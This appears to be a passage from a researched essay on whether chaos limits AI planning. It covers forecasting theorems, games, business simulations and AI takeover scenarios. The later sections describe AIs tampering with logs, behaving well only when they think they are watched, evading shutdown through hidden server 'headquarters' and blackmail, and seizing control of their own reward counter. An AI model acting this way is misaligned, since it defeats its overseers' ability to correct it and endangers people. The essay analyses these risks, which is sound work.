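Longer tasks need only slightly more foresight. Yu and colleagues measured regret, which is how much worse the controller does than if she had known every shock from the start. To keep total regret below a fixed amount, the number of predictions has to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. For the doubling number, going from a thousand steps to a million takes fewer than four extra predictions. The controller can plan over the stretch she can foresee, carry out the first action, and then plan again. This simple method, which engineers call model predictive control,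 comes close to the best possible result, even when an adversary chooses the shocks from a limited range.

These theorems assume that the predictions are exact, the system is linear and the controller's actions can be as large as needed. Yu and colleagues leave the other cases open. Foresight helps much more when preparation takes a long time, since a town can't build a flood wall on the day of the flood. In *Online Convex Optimization Using Predictions*, Chen, Agarwal and colleagues (2015) studied a related kind of repeated decision with noisy forecasts. They found that looking a fixed distance ahead was enough to do well by two standard measures at once when the errors were random in a realistic way, but not in adversarial settings, however long that distance was.

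Sometimes foresight beyond a certain point cannot improve the current decision. *How long is long enough?* (2024), on the scheduling of energy storage, defines a forecast horizon as a planning period long enough that no later prices could change the best decision now. Suppose a battery's owner knows that tonight's prices will be so high that she should sell everything she has stored, whatever happens tomorrow. Even a perfect forecast of tomorrow's prices would then be no use to her until tonight, because those prices don't affect whether she should charge the battery this afternoon.

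Looking further ahead can also make a plan worse. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied planners that have to learn from limited data how their actions affect the world. They randomly generated 1,000 small problems, each with ten states and two actions. In each state, the actions bring different rewards and have different chances of leading to each state. The planner estimates these rewards and chances from a sample of past moves, then picks the strategy that looks best according to those estimates.

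Jiang and colleagues varied how far ahead the planners looked by changing a discount factor γ, so that a reward t steps away counted for γ^t of its value. They scored the resulting strategies with γ = 0.99, which corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead. But the planners did best on average with a planning γ between about 0.4 and 0.65, or only two or three steps ahead. The best planning γ rose as the planners got more data.

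The reason is overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. These problems have 2^10 = 1,024 possible strategies. A planner who looks only at the immediate reward has just one to consider, but if she looks far enough ahead, at least 256 could be the best, depending on how actions lead from state to state. With so many candidates, one may look best because of errors in her model. Jiang and colleagues also proved a two-part limit on the planner's loss. As she looks further ahead, one part falls because she ignores fewer of the consequences, while the other rises because errors in the model do more damage. Collecting more data reduces the second part.

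Feedback doesn't remove this problem, since the strategies in these experiments already choose each action after observing the current state. So the result supports the sceptics. If everyone's models of society are poor, an AI that plans decades ahead might do worse than one that plans for next year. But the random problems probably exaggerate the harm from planning further ahead. Each action can lead to five of the ten states, so the effects of a choice fade within a few steps, whereas an investment or a new law can have effects for decades.

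The same result suggests that a superhuman planner could gain an advantage from a more accurate model, which would let it usefully look further ahead. Jiang and colleagues found a similar effect when the model was accurate but computing time was limited. They used a program that simulates possible futures before each move in a game about collecting rocks. As they increased the number of simulations from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000, the best distance to look ahead also increased. How much an AI would gain depends on how much headroom there is for better models of society.

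Recent AI planners show the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) describes one that makes a new observation at every step of a simulated control task and then plans six steps ahead. On each of four tasks, the best planning distance was between 6 and 14 steps. Planning 20 steps ahead instead of six lowered the score by 9% to 86% on three of the tasks and raised it only on the fourth, balancing a pole on a cart.

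More accurate prediction doesn't always lead to better plans, so forecasting scores can be a poor measure of planning ability. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of an AI model that learns to predict its surroundings and then plans with those predictions. The version that best predicted the next step was the worst of the three at reaching distant goals. This may be because its sharper predictions led the planner to choose extreme actions. But the versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account, and three versions are too few to identify the cause.

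Not all language models make good use of feedback. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that every model it covers made more mistakes when choosing three actions ahead instead of one, even when it could see the results of its earlier actions. Some, including Google's Gemini 2.5 models, did best early in a task and got worse as results accumulated. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best in the middle, which suggests that it was learning something from the earlier results. These models date from 2025, and their successors may do better, but a planner benefits from frequent observation only if it can interpret what it observes.

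### Plans that need little prediction

Money and allies are worth gathering even without a detailed forecast because they are useful in many futures. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this idea by defining power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measuring it by how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals.

For example, suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left path leads to one final outcome, and the right path leads to a choice between two. The goal determines how much each outcome is worth, and across the possible goals these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The left path is then worth 1/2 on average, and the right path is worth 2/3 because the agent can take the better of its two outcomes. If the agent could choose from ten outcomes, the average would be 10/11, or about 0.91.

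The main theorem relies on symmetry. Suppose the right path offers a copy of every outcome on the left, plus others. Swapping the values of matching outcomes then turns any goal that favors going left into one that favors going right. Going right is therefore best for at least as many goals as going left. After shutdown only one outcome is possible, so for most goals the best strategy is to avoid it.

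Several assumptions limit what the theorem implies about real AI systems. It covers agents that always act optimally in a world with a finite number of states, all of which they can observe. The result about final outcomes assumes the agent also cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. "Most goals" means most of the ways to shuffle the values among the outcomes, counted equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify good goals. They expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking would take power away from others.

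The theorem also varies the agent's goals, whereas a long-range planner usually knows her goal and is unsure about the future. The calculation at the fork still works if she doesn't know what the outcomes will be worth but will find out before she has to choose one. The right path is then worth 2/3 to her and the left path 1/2, for the same reason as before. She gains from keeping her options open because she expects to learn later, which makes this a plan with feedback.

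However, each extra option adds less than the one before. In the example, going from one outcome to ten raises the average by 0.41, while going from ten to a hundred raises it by only 0.08. An AI might well be better than people at acquiring resources, but much of that advantage could come from its short-horizon skill.

### Whether chaos makes a system easier to steer

One critic of Heninger and Johnson turned their argument around, claiming that chaotic systems are steerable because somebody who can make tiny changes to them can produce large effects. Given precise enough knowledge of the system, the critic argued, even a very weak influence can direct it a long way into the future.

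In the early 1980s, NASA used small amounts of leftover fuel and several passes by the Moon to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to meet a comet in 1985. So little fuel was enough because the spacecraft's path was very sensitive to small changes. The engineers were steering through a three-body system, the kind Amodei uses as his example of unpredictability. They could track the spacecraft and correct its course along the way, and little else disturbed it.

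Without those advantages, sensitivity is much less useful. In the doubling example, a push of 0.001 at the first step moves x by about 500 after 20 steps. But the measurement error and the shocks grow in the same way, and together they can move x by about 2,100. The planner's small push has a large effect, but she can't tell where x will end up. Another commenter replied to the critic that anyone who knew a system's state precisely enough to steer it like this could also predict it, so if the system is unpredictable in practice, nobody has that knowledge.

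Steering therefore usually needs repeated corrections, and it fails once the planner loses contact with the system or can't act without being detected. One participant in the debate found this mildly reassuring about manipulation. If an AI had to keep nudging a person to keep them on course, some time away from it might break its influence. Time away wouldn't help against changes that last by themselves, such as a signed contract. A planner can also leave behind something that keeps making corrections, such as a loyal employee or a computer program.

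Other people may also be correcting the system towards their own goals. The same participant argued that these people could cancel out a much more intelligent planner's influence if they observed and reacted faster, unless the planner disabled them. The doubling example supports this. If someone holds x near zero by correcting it at every step, an intruder who adds a push of 0.001 each time widens x's range only from 0.003 to 0.004.

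The AI can also have the advantage. If it corrects at every step while its rivals correct only at every fifth step, and both can push x as hard as they like, the AI can keep x close to its own target about four-fifths of the time, and it needs to look no more than one step ahead.

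## How much better planning gains against skilled opponents

An AI that corrects its course five times as often as its rivals can get its way most of the time without seeing far ahead. Choosing slightly better actions could have a similar effect, because winning a contest only requires doing better than the opponent, even if both do badly. In the LessWrong discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, one commenter argued that a planner often needs to be only "one step ahead" of an adversary to win the whole prize, such as dominance of a market, and gave the example of an army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy.

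Something like this happened in June 1944, when Allied forecasters spotted a brief improvement in the weather over the English Channel and the Normandy landings went ahead on 6 June. German forecasters had fewer observations from the Atlantic and expected the weather to prevent an invasion, so Erwin Rommel, who commanded the defence of the coast, had gone home to Germany. But the Allies' advantage came largely from their extra observations, and they could not have used it without an invasion fleet.

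### When a small edge adds up

Suppose that two sides compete over a series of decisions, and the better planner has a 52% chance of winning each one. The decisions are independent and count equally, and whoever wins most of them wins the contest. If there are N decisions, where N is a large odd number, the better planner's chance of winning the contest is roughly

Φ(0.04 × √N)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. This gives about 66% for 101 decisions and about 90% for 1,001. If everything depends on a single gamble, the chance stays at 52%.

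A planner's advantage could therefore still matter even if chaos kept it very small on each decision. An advantage half as large would need four times as many decisions to have the same effect.

But real decisions are rarely independent. If the 1,001 decisions fall into 11 equal groups, and a shared cause such as a recession makes every decision in a group go the same way, the better planner's chance drops from 90% to about 55%. A war or a takeover attempt may also depend on a few moments that outweigh everything else.

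The size of the stakes matters too. A gambler who wins 52% of even-money bets and stakes 4% of her money each time will typically have a little more than twice her starting money after 1,000 bets. If she stakes 10% each time, she will typically lose almost two-thirds of it, because a loss followed by an equal percentage gain leaves her with less than she had before. So a planner with a small edge needs many opportunities with modest stakes and has to survive the bad runs.

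### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

Barak and Edelman expect superior information processing to help engineers much more than leaders. They imagine two rival firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI.

In the human-run firm, an AI adviser can simulate the effects of a decision and suggest options, but it has to justify its advice in terms of something people can measure. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to increase market share. The chief executive then decides and can check later whether market share rose.

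An AI chief executive would have an advantage only if it could find good strategies that nobody could explain briefly. Barak and Edelman compare such a strategy to a chess program's queen sacrifice, which works because the program has an answer to every line of play that could follow. The only full explanation may be an enormous tree of moves. The firm would also have to follow the strategy to the end to benefit, so its directors would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible directors would do this, and they also doubt that such elaborate strategies work.

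They add that checking a solution is generally easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, although it took scientists a very long time to discover. Similarly, an AI might find a strategy and then explain it to people, who could use it without giving up control. This is a good reply when the strategy has a short justification, but it is less convincing when the strategy rests on thousands of small judgements about customers and rivals, because the directors can't check them all.

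Commenters on the essay disagreed about which firm would win if the two planned equally well. One thought people with AI advisers would do better because others would trust them more, which helps anyone who needs allies. Another asked what would stop a "human with AI advisor" from turning into an AI with a human attached. If the chief executive approves nearly everything the adviser suggests, the two firms differ mainly in how long they take to act.

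The history of chess suggests that people running a firm could eventually contribute nothing to its results, even with the best available AI tools. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, and they presume that the human would now be superfluous. However, chess suits machines unusually well, and a chief executive may know things about her staff and customers that no AI has been told.

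### What leaders' test scores show

Barak and Edelman also cite data on Swedish men from a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues. The men took a cognitive test when they enlisted in the army, on a scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2. Some of the results are:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
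| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The chief executives of large firms earned about three times as much as doctors but had lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. They think it implausible that firms would pay chief executives so much and still overlook cleverer people who could do the job better.

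Critics replied that leadership also takes experience and other abilities, and that selecting people for any of these lowers their average test score. To see how large this effect can be, suppose firms choose the most suitable man in every thousand, and suitability has a correlation of 0.25 with the test score. The chosen men are on average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability. Their average test score is 0.25 × 3.4, or about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the same as for real heads of large firms.

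In this model, a higher score helps as much at the top of the range as in the middle. Men in the top 0.1% of scores are about ten times as likely as other men to become leaders, but only about 1% of leaders come from that group. The Swedish averages are therefore compatible with either steady or diminishing returns to intelligence. They suggest that differences in test scores explain only a small part of why one person leads a large firm and another doesn't, but they are not evidence of what would happen far above the human range.

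The scores also rise with firm size, from 0.4 to 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. This fits the idea that intelligence matters more when a leader's decisions affect more people, although large firms can also be more selective.

Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer used Swedish enlistment data to look at a wider set of traits. They found that the typical head of a large company was in the top 5% of men on a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. But for each man who headed a large company, more than a hundred other male managers had a better combination of these traits and never got such a job. Experience, contacts and luck presumably explain much of why some men got these jobs and others didn't.

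The argument from pay assumes that firms can recognise the better decision-makers. Suppose a chief executive is right 52% of the time on decisions that others get right half the time. It would take about 2,500 decisions, or 250 years at ten major decisions a year, to distinguish her record clearly from luck. A board judges candidates on far less evidence, so it could easily miss an advantage of this size. An AI's developers would struggle to tell whether it had such an advantage for the same reason.

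An AI could gather the evidence faster if copies of it ran many companies. If 250 companies each made ten major decisions a year, the copies could collect 2,500 results from each year's decisions, though they would still have to wait for them. No human executive can pool experience on that scale, but an AI could do so without being more intelligent than a human executive.

The economists Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon studied what happened to Danish firms when their chief executives went into hospital. Profitability and investment fell, and the absence of other senior managers had no similar effect. This is fairly strong evidence that leaders matter, because illness is largely unrelated to how a firm is doing. But the study compares having a leader with temporarily lacking one, and most of a leader's value may come from making decisions promptly rather than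 brilliantly.

Comparing one leader with another is harder. Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that much of the apparent effect of individual chief executives on performance could be due to chance, since a leader in charge for a few good years looks skilled even if she was only lucky. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin disputed his method in 2017 and found a much larger effect. Researchers with data on thousands of firms disagree about how much the choice of human leader matters, so they can say little about how far an AI might surpass the best human leaders.

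### Games with chance and hidden information

Games allow cleaner comparisons because a machine and a person can play thousands of times under the same rules. Chess has no luck or hidden information, but some other games have both.

In January 2017, Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. (The big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the stakes.) Over a few hands, luck can easily outweigh this edge. Assuming a typical hand swings by roughly 15 big blinds, a player with Libratus's edge has only a 54% chance of being ahead after 100 hands. That chance rises to 84% after 10,000 hands and more than 99.9% after 120,000.

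Libratus could not predict the next card any better than its opponents could. It had calculated a strategy close to an equilibrium, which is a way of mixing bets and bluffs that no opponent can beat on average, even one who knows the strategy. Its opponents lost money by departing from the equilibrium. Libratus also worked out better responses overnight to the bets its opponents were using against it. This case fits badly with Premise 2, the claim that planning is worth only as much as prediction allows, because Libratus planned much better than its opponents under the same uncertainty about the cards.

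The equilibrium guarantee holds only for two players with directly opposed interests. Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, nevertheless beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Its winning margin over 10,000 hands was slightly less than two standard errors, so it was weaker evidence than Libratus's result. Poker also resets after each hand. Players can't use their winnings from one hand to change the rules of the next, and they don't make treaties with each other.

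Stratego requires longer plans. Each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks are hidden from the other, and a game can last hundreds of moves. In 2022, DeepMind's DeepNash won 84% of its 50 ranked games against experienced online players without searching ahead through possible moves. It had learned which moves tend to work by playing against itself. In 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues announced a program, trained for a few thousand dollars, that they described as vastly superhuman. They said earlier efforts costing millions had failed to match the best humans.

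Top Stratego players were well below the limit of what hidden information allows, though those earlier efforts alone might have suggested they were near it. Uncertainty about an opponent is therefore not enough to make human experts nearly unbeatable, but this doesn't show that statesmen have as much room for improvement.

Diplomacy adds negotiation. Seven players make private promises, which they can break, and then move their armies at the same time. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, about twice its opponents' average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top tenth of players who took part in more than one game. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues later found that Cicero's strength was mainly in its moves, and that it was still poor at deceiving and persuading people. Cicero therefore planned well against unpredictable people,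 but it was far from winning every game.

These programs had advantages that a planner in the real world lacks. Barak and Edelman point out that a program playing a game such as chess has a limited set of legal moves and can return to a position to try something else. They also explain why training an AI on long tasks is hard when the only reward comes at the end. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about 1 in 23,000 gets through 1,000. A program can play millions of games to find the few that work. Nobody can rerun a decade of history, so a strategist must learn from past cases and simulations, or from tasks that give useful feedback along the way.

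### How much skill can make up for fewer resources

An AI attempting a takeover would probably start with far less money, equipment and legal authority than its opponents. Chess players can study such unequal contests through games at material odds, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces.

In 2007 the program Rybka gave the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest an extra pawn in each of eight games and won the match 5½–2½. In 2016 Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, 2½–1½ over four games with different handicaps. Newer programs can give top players the 2.4 pawns that Alexander cites. Volunteers have adapted the program Leela to play without a knight or even its queen, and it still beats many club players in fast games. It does this partly by steering towards complicated positions where people tend to make mistakes.

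How large a handicap a program can overcome therefore depends on how often its opponent makes mistakes. A lost position stays lost against a perfect player, however clever the other side is. Under the rules of chess, a player with only a king can't win even against a beginner. A superhuman planner could likewise face a disadvantage that no strategy would overcome, and better human defences would make that more likely.

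Odds chess also leaves out most of what could change the balance outside a game. The pieces a player starts with are almost all she will ever have, whereas an AI could earn money or recruit help. Its opponents could bring in more people, or change the rules to cut off its access to its computers. Both chess players can also see the whole board, so neither can prepare in secret. A measured advantage of two pawns can't be converted into an amount of money or a number of soldiers.

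### Simulated businesses and wars

Researchers can use language models to test planning in settings closer to ordinary life. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave AI agents $500 each to run a simulated vending machine. The agents had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee over many simulated months. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of about $2,200, while the one person who tried the task ended with about $840.

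A single attempt by one person is a very weak standard for skilled human performance. Some agents also failed badly, which the averages don't show. Agents forgot orders or assumed that goods had arrived when they hadn't, and some never recovered. One decided that the daily fee was a cybercrime and tried to report it to the FBI. The agents could have avoided such mistakes without great foresight by keeping track of what had already happened and checking their assumptions.

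Andon Labs then built a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000, well ahead of earlier models. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. If that is right, the model earned far less than it could have, even in a small and fairly predictable business, though newer models may have closed much of the gap. But Andon Labs based the estimate on its knowledge of the simulation's design, and no team of skilled humans has shown that it can earn that much without that knowledge.

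Anthropic tried something similar with a real shop in its office in 2025. Its AI shopkeeper lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. In the second phase, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper better tools and added another AI agent as its chief executive. The chief executive reduced the number of discounts, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently far more often than it refused them. Anthropic found that procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more than the chief executive did.

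This is a version of Barak and Edelman's thought experiment, and the result supports their argument. But it is weak evidence about a superhuman planner, because both agents used models that made mistakes no competent shopkeeper would make, and the customers were employees of an AI company who enjoyed trying to trick the agents.

Simulated wars have an even weaker link to real results. Early in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three language models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. The models reasoned about what their rivals intended and sometimes misled them, which a strategist must be able to do. But they played other models rather than experienced officials, and the designer's rules decided what each action achieved. Winning such a game shows that a model can exploit those rules, and nobody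 knows how well the rules match a real crisis.

A better test would give human teams the same AI tools and the same time as a fully automated team, then run many contests in a simulation that neither side had seen. The rules would change unexpectedly, and players could make and break agreements. The designers would still have to choose how chaotic to make the simulated world, which is part of what the test is supposed to settle.

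### What METR's time horizon measures

One widely used measure of AI progress might seem to answer the question directly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes successfully half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, not how long the model takes. A model with a 16-hour time horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 16 hours.

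METR's measure of task length is different from a prediction horizon, which is how far ahead forecasts are useful. A programmer may need 16 hours to fix a complicated fault, but she can run the code after each change and see what happens. A minister may decide in an afternoon whether to build a nuclear power station. That decision would be the shorter task by METR's measure, but its consequences may last for 60 years.

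*Thomas Kwa's Shortform* lists several ways METR's tasks differ from real work. Many require little background knowledge about a particular project, and they tend to be better defined and less messy than real jobs. The time estimates also depend on the comparison group. METR used skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but top engineers would be faster. These differences matter for predicting how useful an AI will be to a software company, and even more for long-range strategy, where people often disagree about what would count as success.

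A model's time horizon can also grow a great deal without any improvement in foresight. Suppose a task has many steps and the model fails if it makes a single uncorrected mistake. If it has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138, so halving the error rate doubles the time horizon.

That kind of reliability would still help a long-range planner. A plan with feedback fails if the planner loses track of its goal or doesn't notice that an earlier step went wrong, as the vending-machine agents sometimes did. A longer time horizon is therefore evidence that an AI could keep a complicated project going if it can check each step. But it doesn't show whether the AI would pick a better project than a skilled human when the results take years to appear.

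## The first conclusion: catastrophe without a superhuman planner

An AI that finishes long projects reliably but chooses them no better than a skilled human would might still be dangerous. Some people infer this from the argument about unpredictability. They reason that if nobody can plan much better than skilled humans, the danger from AI must come from its other advantages, such as speed, numbers and short-horizon skill, which may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

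### The missing premise

A ceiling on planning doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Even if no burglar could ever pick locks better than a good locksmith, whether a good locksmith could get into a particular bank would still depend on the bank's security.

Steps 1 to 4 likewise flatten the curve for catastrophe without fixing its height, so the conclusion needs a further premise:

5. An AI that plans about as well as skilled humans, and has large advantages of other kinds, could cause a catastrophe.

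Premise 5 alone implies the conclusion. Anyone who accepts it can ignore chaos, because such an AI would be dangerous whether or not a better planner would be more dangerous.

How much the ceiling should change someone's mind depends on why she was worried. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and 15 of those points come from scenarios in which an AI outplans everyone. If she comes to think this is nearly impossible, her estimate should fall to little more than 5%. If she had based the whole 20% on AIs' speed and numbers, it should hardly move. Edelman (benedelman on LessWrong) agreed that his and Barak's argument should lower some people's estimates but doesn't rule out catastrophe.

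### How training could create long-term goals

Barak and Edelman expect developers to train powerful AI systems mostly on short tasks. They argue that humans would lose control only if every such system in the key domains developed more or less the same long-term goal anyway, which they consider unlikely. For example, an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future code could write one bad test, accept a low score for it, and then pass that test easily on every later task. Barak and Edelman don't expect it to do this, because its training rewarded each task separately rather than the total across tasks.

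Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote a long reply. He shares their doubts about an AI that outwits humanity through complex long-range strategy, and he agrees that AI will probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks. But he thinks they considered only one source of long-term goals, that developers might deliberately train a long-range planner because they want one. He described two ways such goals could arise by accident.

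In one scenario, a company uses AI to write its software. The company can judge the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain it, or by running it and watching what happens, including what users say in the first hour. Running the code is usually more informative, especially if the AI programs better than the company's staff. But judging the code by its results also rewards an AI that hides faults, for example by altering logs or deleting complaints.

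Suppose the company finds out weeks later, perhaps because customers have stopped coming back, and trains the AI on these incidents as examples of what not to do. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that the company would later discover. In the second case, its goals now extend to what happens weeks after each task ends, even though the company wanted an AI with short-term goals. The same thing can happen again over months or years, until the only failures left are those that people can't correct.

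In an invented example, 90 of a company's 100 candidate systems tamper carelessly, 5 are honest, and 5 tamper only when nobody will ever find out. In each round of checks, the company catches and discards a fifth of the remaining careless systems. After 20 rounds, about one careless system and all ten others remain. Visible misconduct has almost disappeared, but about half of the systems with a clean record are dishonest. Real training adjusts one system instead of discarding many, but it also can't favour honesty over concealment if both lead to the same record.

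In 2022, Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem soon enough to matter if developers kept using roughly the same methods. The figure is for tampering that seriously reduces the usefulness of AI, which is much less severe than a catastrophe.

His other explanation, which doesn't involve tampering, is that an AI might happen to acquire some arbitrary long-term goal during training. If it understands that training would change this goal whenever it performed badly, it has a reason to perform well. Almost any long-term goal would therefore lead it to perform well, but only a narrow range of short-term goals would, such as wanting to do well on the training task itself. So training that rewards good performance could produce either kind of AI. Testing its behaviour wouldn't settle which kind it was, because an AI with a hidden goal would behave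 well whenever it thought it was in training. Christiano gave about a 25% chance that this becomes a serious issue soon enough to matter and resists simple fixes.

Christiano says that both explanations could apply to an AI whose long-range reasoning is at or below the human level. The AI at the software company, for example, only has to anticipate what its inspectors will check next month. He also suspects that most long-range planning consists of short stretches of reasoning about distant events, although he grants that developing a deep understanding of a subject may take longer practice.

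Edelman doubted that companies would overlook the tampering for so long. He argued that the AI would have to hide it almost perfectly, and he expected some of the damage to come to light and alarm people. He compared a company that uses a misaligned AI to one with a dishonest employee or shoddy accounts. Companies spend money to prevent both because they suffer the losses themselves, whereas the harm from burning fossil fuels falls almost entirely on other people.

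Another commenter also expected society to bear most of the harm from misaligned AI. If an AI starts to falsify accounts, the quickest remedy is to train it on the incidents until it stops, and the company has little reason to ask whether it has become honest or has only learned to avoid getting caught. The commenter compared this to the overuse of antibiotics. Edelman and this commenter agree that companies will respond to losses, but disagree about whether the quick remedy would also remove the danger.

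Edelman also called the idea of a hidden long-term goal speculative but plausible. He argued that an AI with such a goal has to work out during each task that good performance serves that goal, while an AI that just wants to do the task can learn from every example. He therefore expected training to favour the AI with the simpler motive. He wrote that his and Barak's argument would fail only if deception arose "extremely consistently". Christiano agreed that deception would probably be inconsistent, particularly if developers tried to prevent it. But developers might not be able to tell which systems were deceptive, or might find that the honest ones were less useful and stop using them.

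Barak's remedy is to divide the work among AIs, each with its own objective. One would propose a feature and name the measurable result it should have, such as a faster website. Others would write the code, test it and evaluate the results. Christiano expects companies to do something like this and is fairly optimistic about it. But he compares the people in charge to someone with no technical training overseeing senior engineers at Amazon who care only about looking good today. The engineers would dispute one another's tests, and the overseer would struggle to tell who was right. Christiano would accept a 75% chance that all this turns out not to be a problem, but he finds 99% hard to defend. Barak replied that he doesn't like to put probabilities on such events and isn't sure that 75% and 90% differ meaningfully.

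### From motive to means

Christiano's two mechanisms could give an AI a motive for a takeover, but premise 5 also requires the means. He argues that if AI systems become superhuman at short tasks, people will depend on some of them to contain the others, and the guards may have the same hidden goals as the systems they guard. He thinks defenders could win against much more capable attackers in some fields, for example cybersecurity, though he didn't think they were winning at the time. He worries about targets that are harder to protect. He put the risk at 10–20%, depending on how it is measured, so he agreed with Barak and Edelman that AI will probably not take over the world.

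The last step in his scenario, ending human control, requires the most foresight. An AI can practise hiding a fault in software thousands of times, but it can't rehearse this step, so it has to judge how governments, companies and other AI systems would respond to something that has never happened. People who organise coups make similar judgements without superhuman skill, and they often get them wrong.

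The commenter Sam Marks suggested a case that needs even less planning, in an exchange in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*. He imagined an AI that learns to write long-term business plans by imitating human experts. Suppose its real aim is a low number in the part of the computer's memory that recorded its errors during training, and it cares only about the number at the end of the current task. Normally it can get a low number only by writing a good plan. But if it gradually gains resources through legitimate work, it may one day be able to take control of the computer and set the number itself. It would then take that drastic step without ever having planned to.

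Edelman asked why an AI that was good at predicting wouldn't foresee this opportunity, and why it would be more likely to take over in this way than an ambitious person with AI tools. Marks agreed that such a person might succeed, which he would call misuse. Edelman then suggested that the same remedies, including coordination and the threat of mutual destruction, could stop either of them, as long as the AI wasn't much more capable than its opponents. Threats might not deter Marks's AI, however, because its only goal is the current task, and what people do afterwards doesn't affect that.

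### Strength in numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if each was no more capable than a skilled person, because there could be so many of them. He assumes for the sake of argument that the systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves their reasons for other essays.

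His calculation relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He adapts figures from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra and assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations, while running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run a single copy for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

which is about 300 million years. It could equally run 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

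These figures are rough, but even if each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would still be 30 million of them, enough for a very large organisation. A more serious objection is that people could switch the computers off. Karnofsky replies that the AI systems would first look for a "headquarters", meaning property and servers that are safe from shutdown. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or make it look as if a company's computers were doing their normal work. From there they could make money, break into other systems and develop weapons, and attack only when they were strong enough.

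Restricting the number of AI systems might not prevent this. Karnofsky points out that if people ran only a few, there would be plenty of unused computing power for sale. A single AI that escaped through a security hole could rent some of it through human allies and make copies of itself. To outsiders, the operation might look like an ordinary trading firm.

The AI systems could quickly check the results of much of this work. They would know within days whether a break-in or a trading strategy had succeeded, and they could gather money and allies without a detailed forecast. They would need more foresight to decide which people to trust, how to stay hidden and when to attack. Karnofsky compares the AI systems to people in a country before a revolution, who mostly avoid hopeless isolated attacks until they see a chance to act together. Revolutionaries manage this with human foresight, though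 many misjudge the moment.

Large numbers also make secrecy harder. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the plan in a given year, people would get about 300 warnings a year. Karnofsky expects some warnings, including scattered cases of AI systems caught stealing or lying, but he doubts they would make the whole world stop using AI. His argument therefore depends on how people respond to such incidents as well as on the number of copies.

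### One more actor among many

Barak wrote that an AI that plans no better than people might deceive them and seek power, but the world already has actors like that, and the AI wouldn't dominate everyone else. Dictators and criminal gangs do a great deal of harm, yet none has taken over the world, partly because so many other people have reasons to resist.

This reply is strong if there is only one such AI, or several with conflicting aims, but weaker if most AI systems in use are copies of a few models. Human conspirators differ from one another, and some lose their nerve or change sides. Copies of one model share the same training, so a hidden flaw in one is probably present in the rest.

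Suppose a company uses ten AI systems as guards, and each has a 10% chance of having goals that would lead it to join a revolt. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten would join is one in ten billion. If the ten are copies of one model, that probability could be close to one in ten, in which case adding more copies would hardly improve the company's security.

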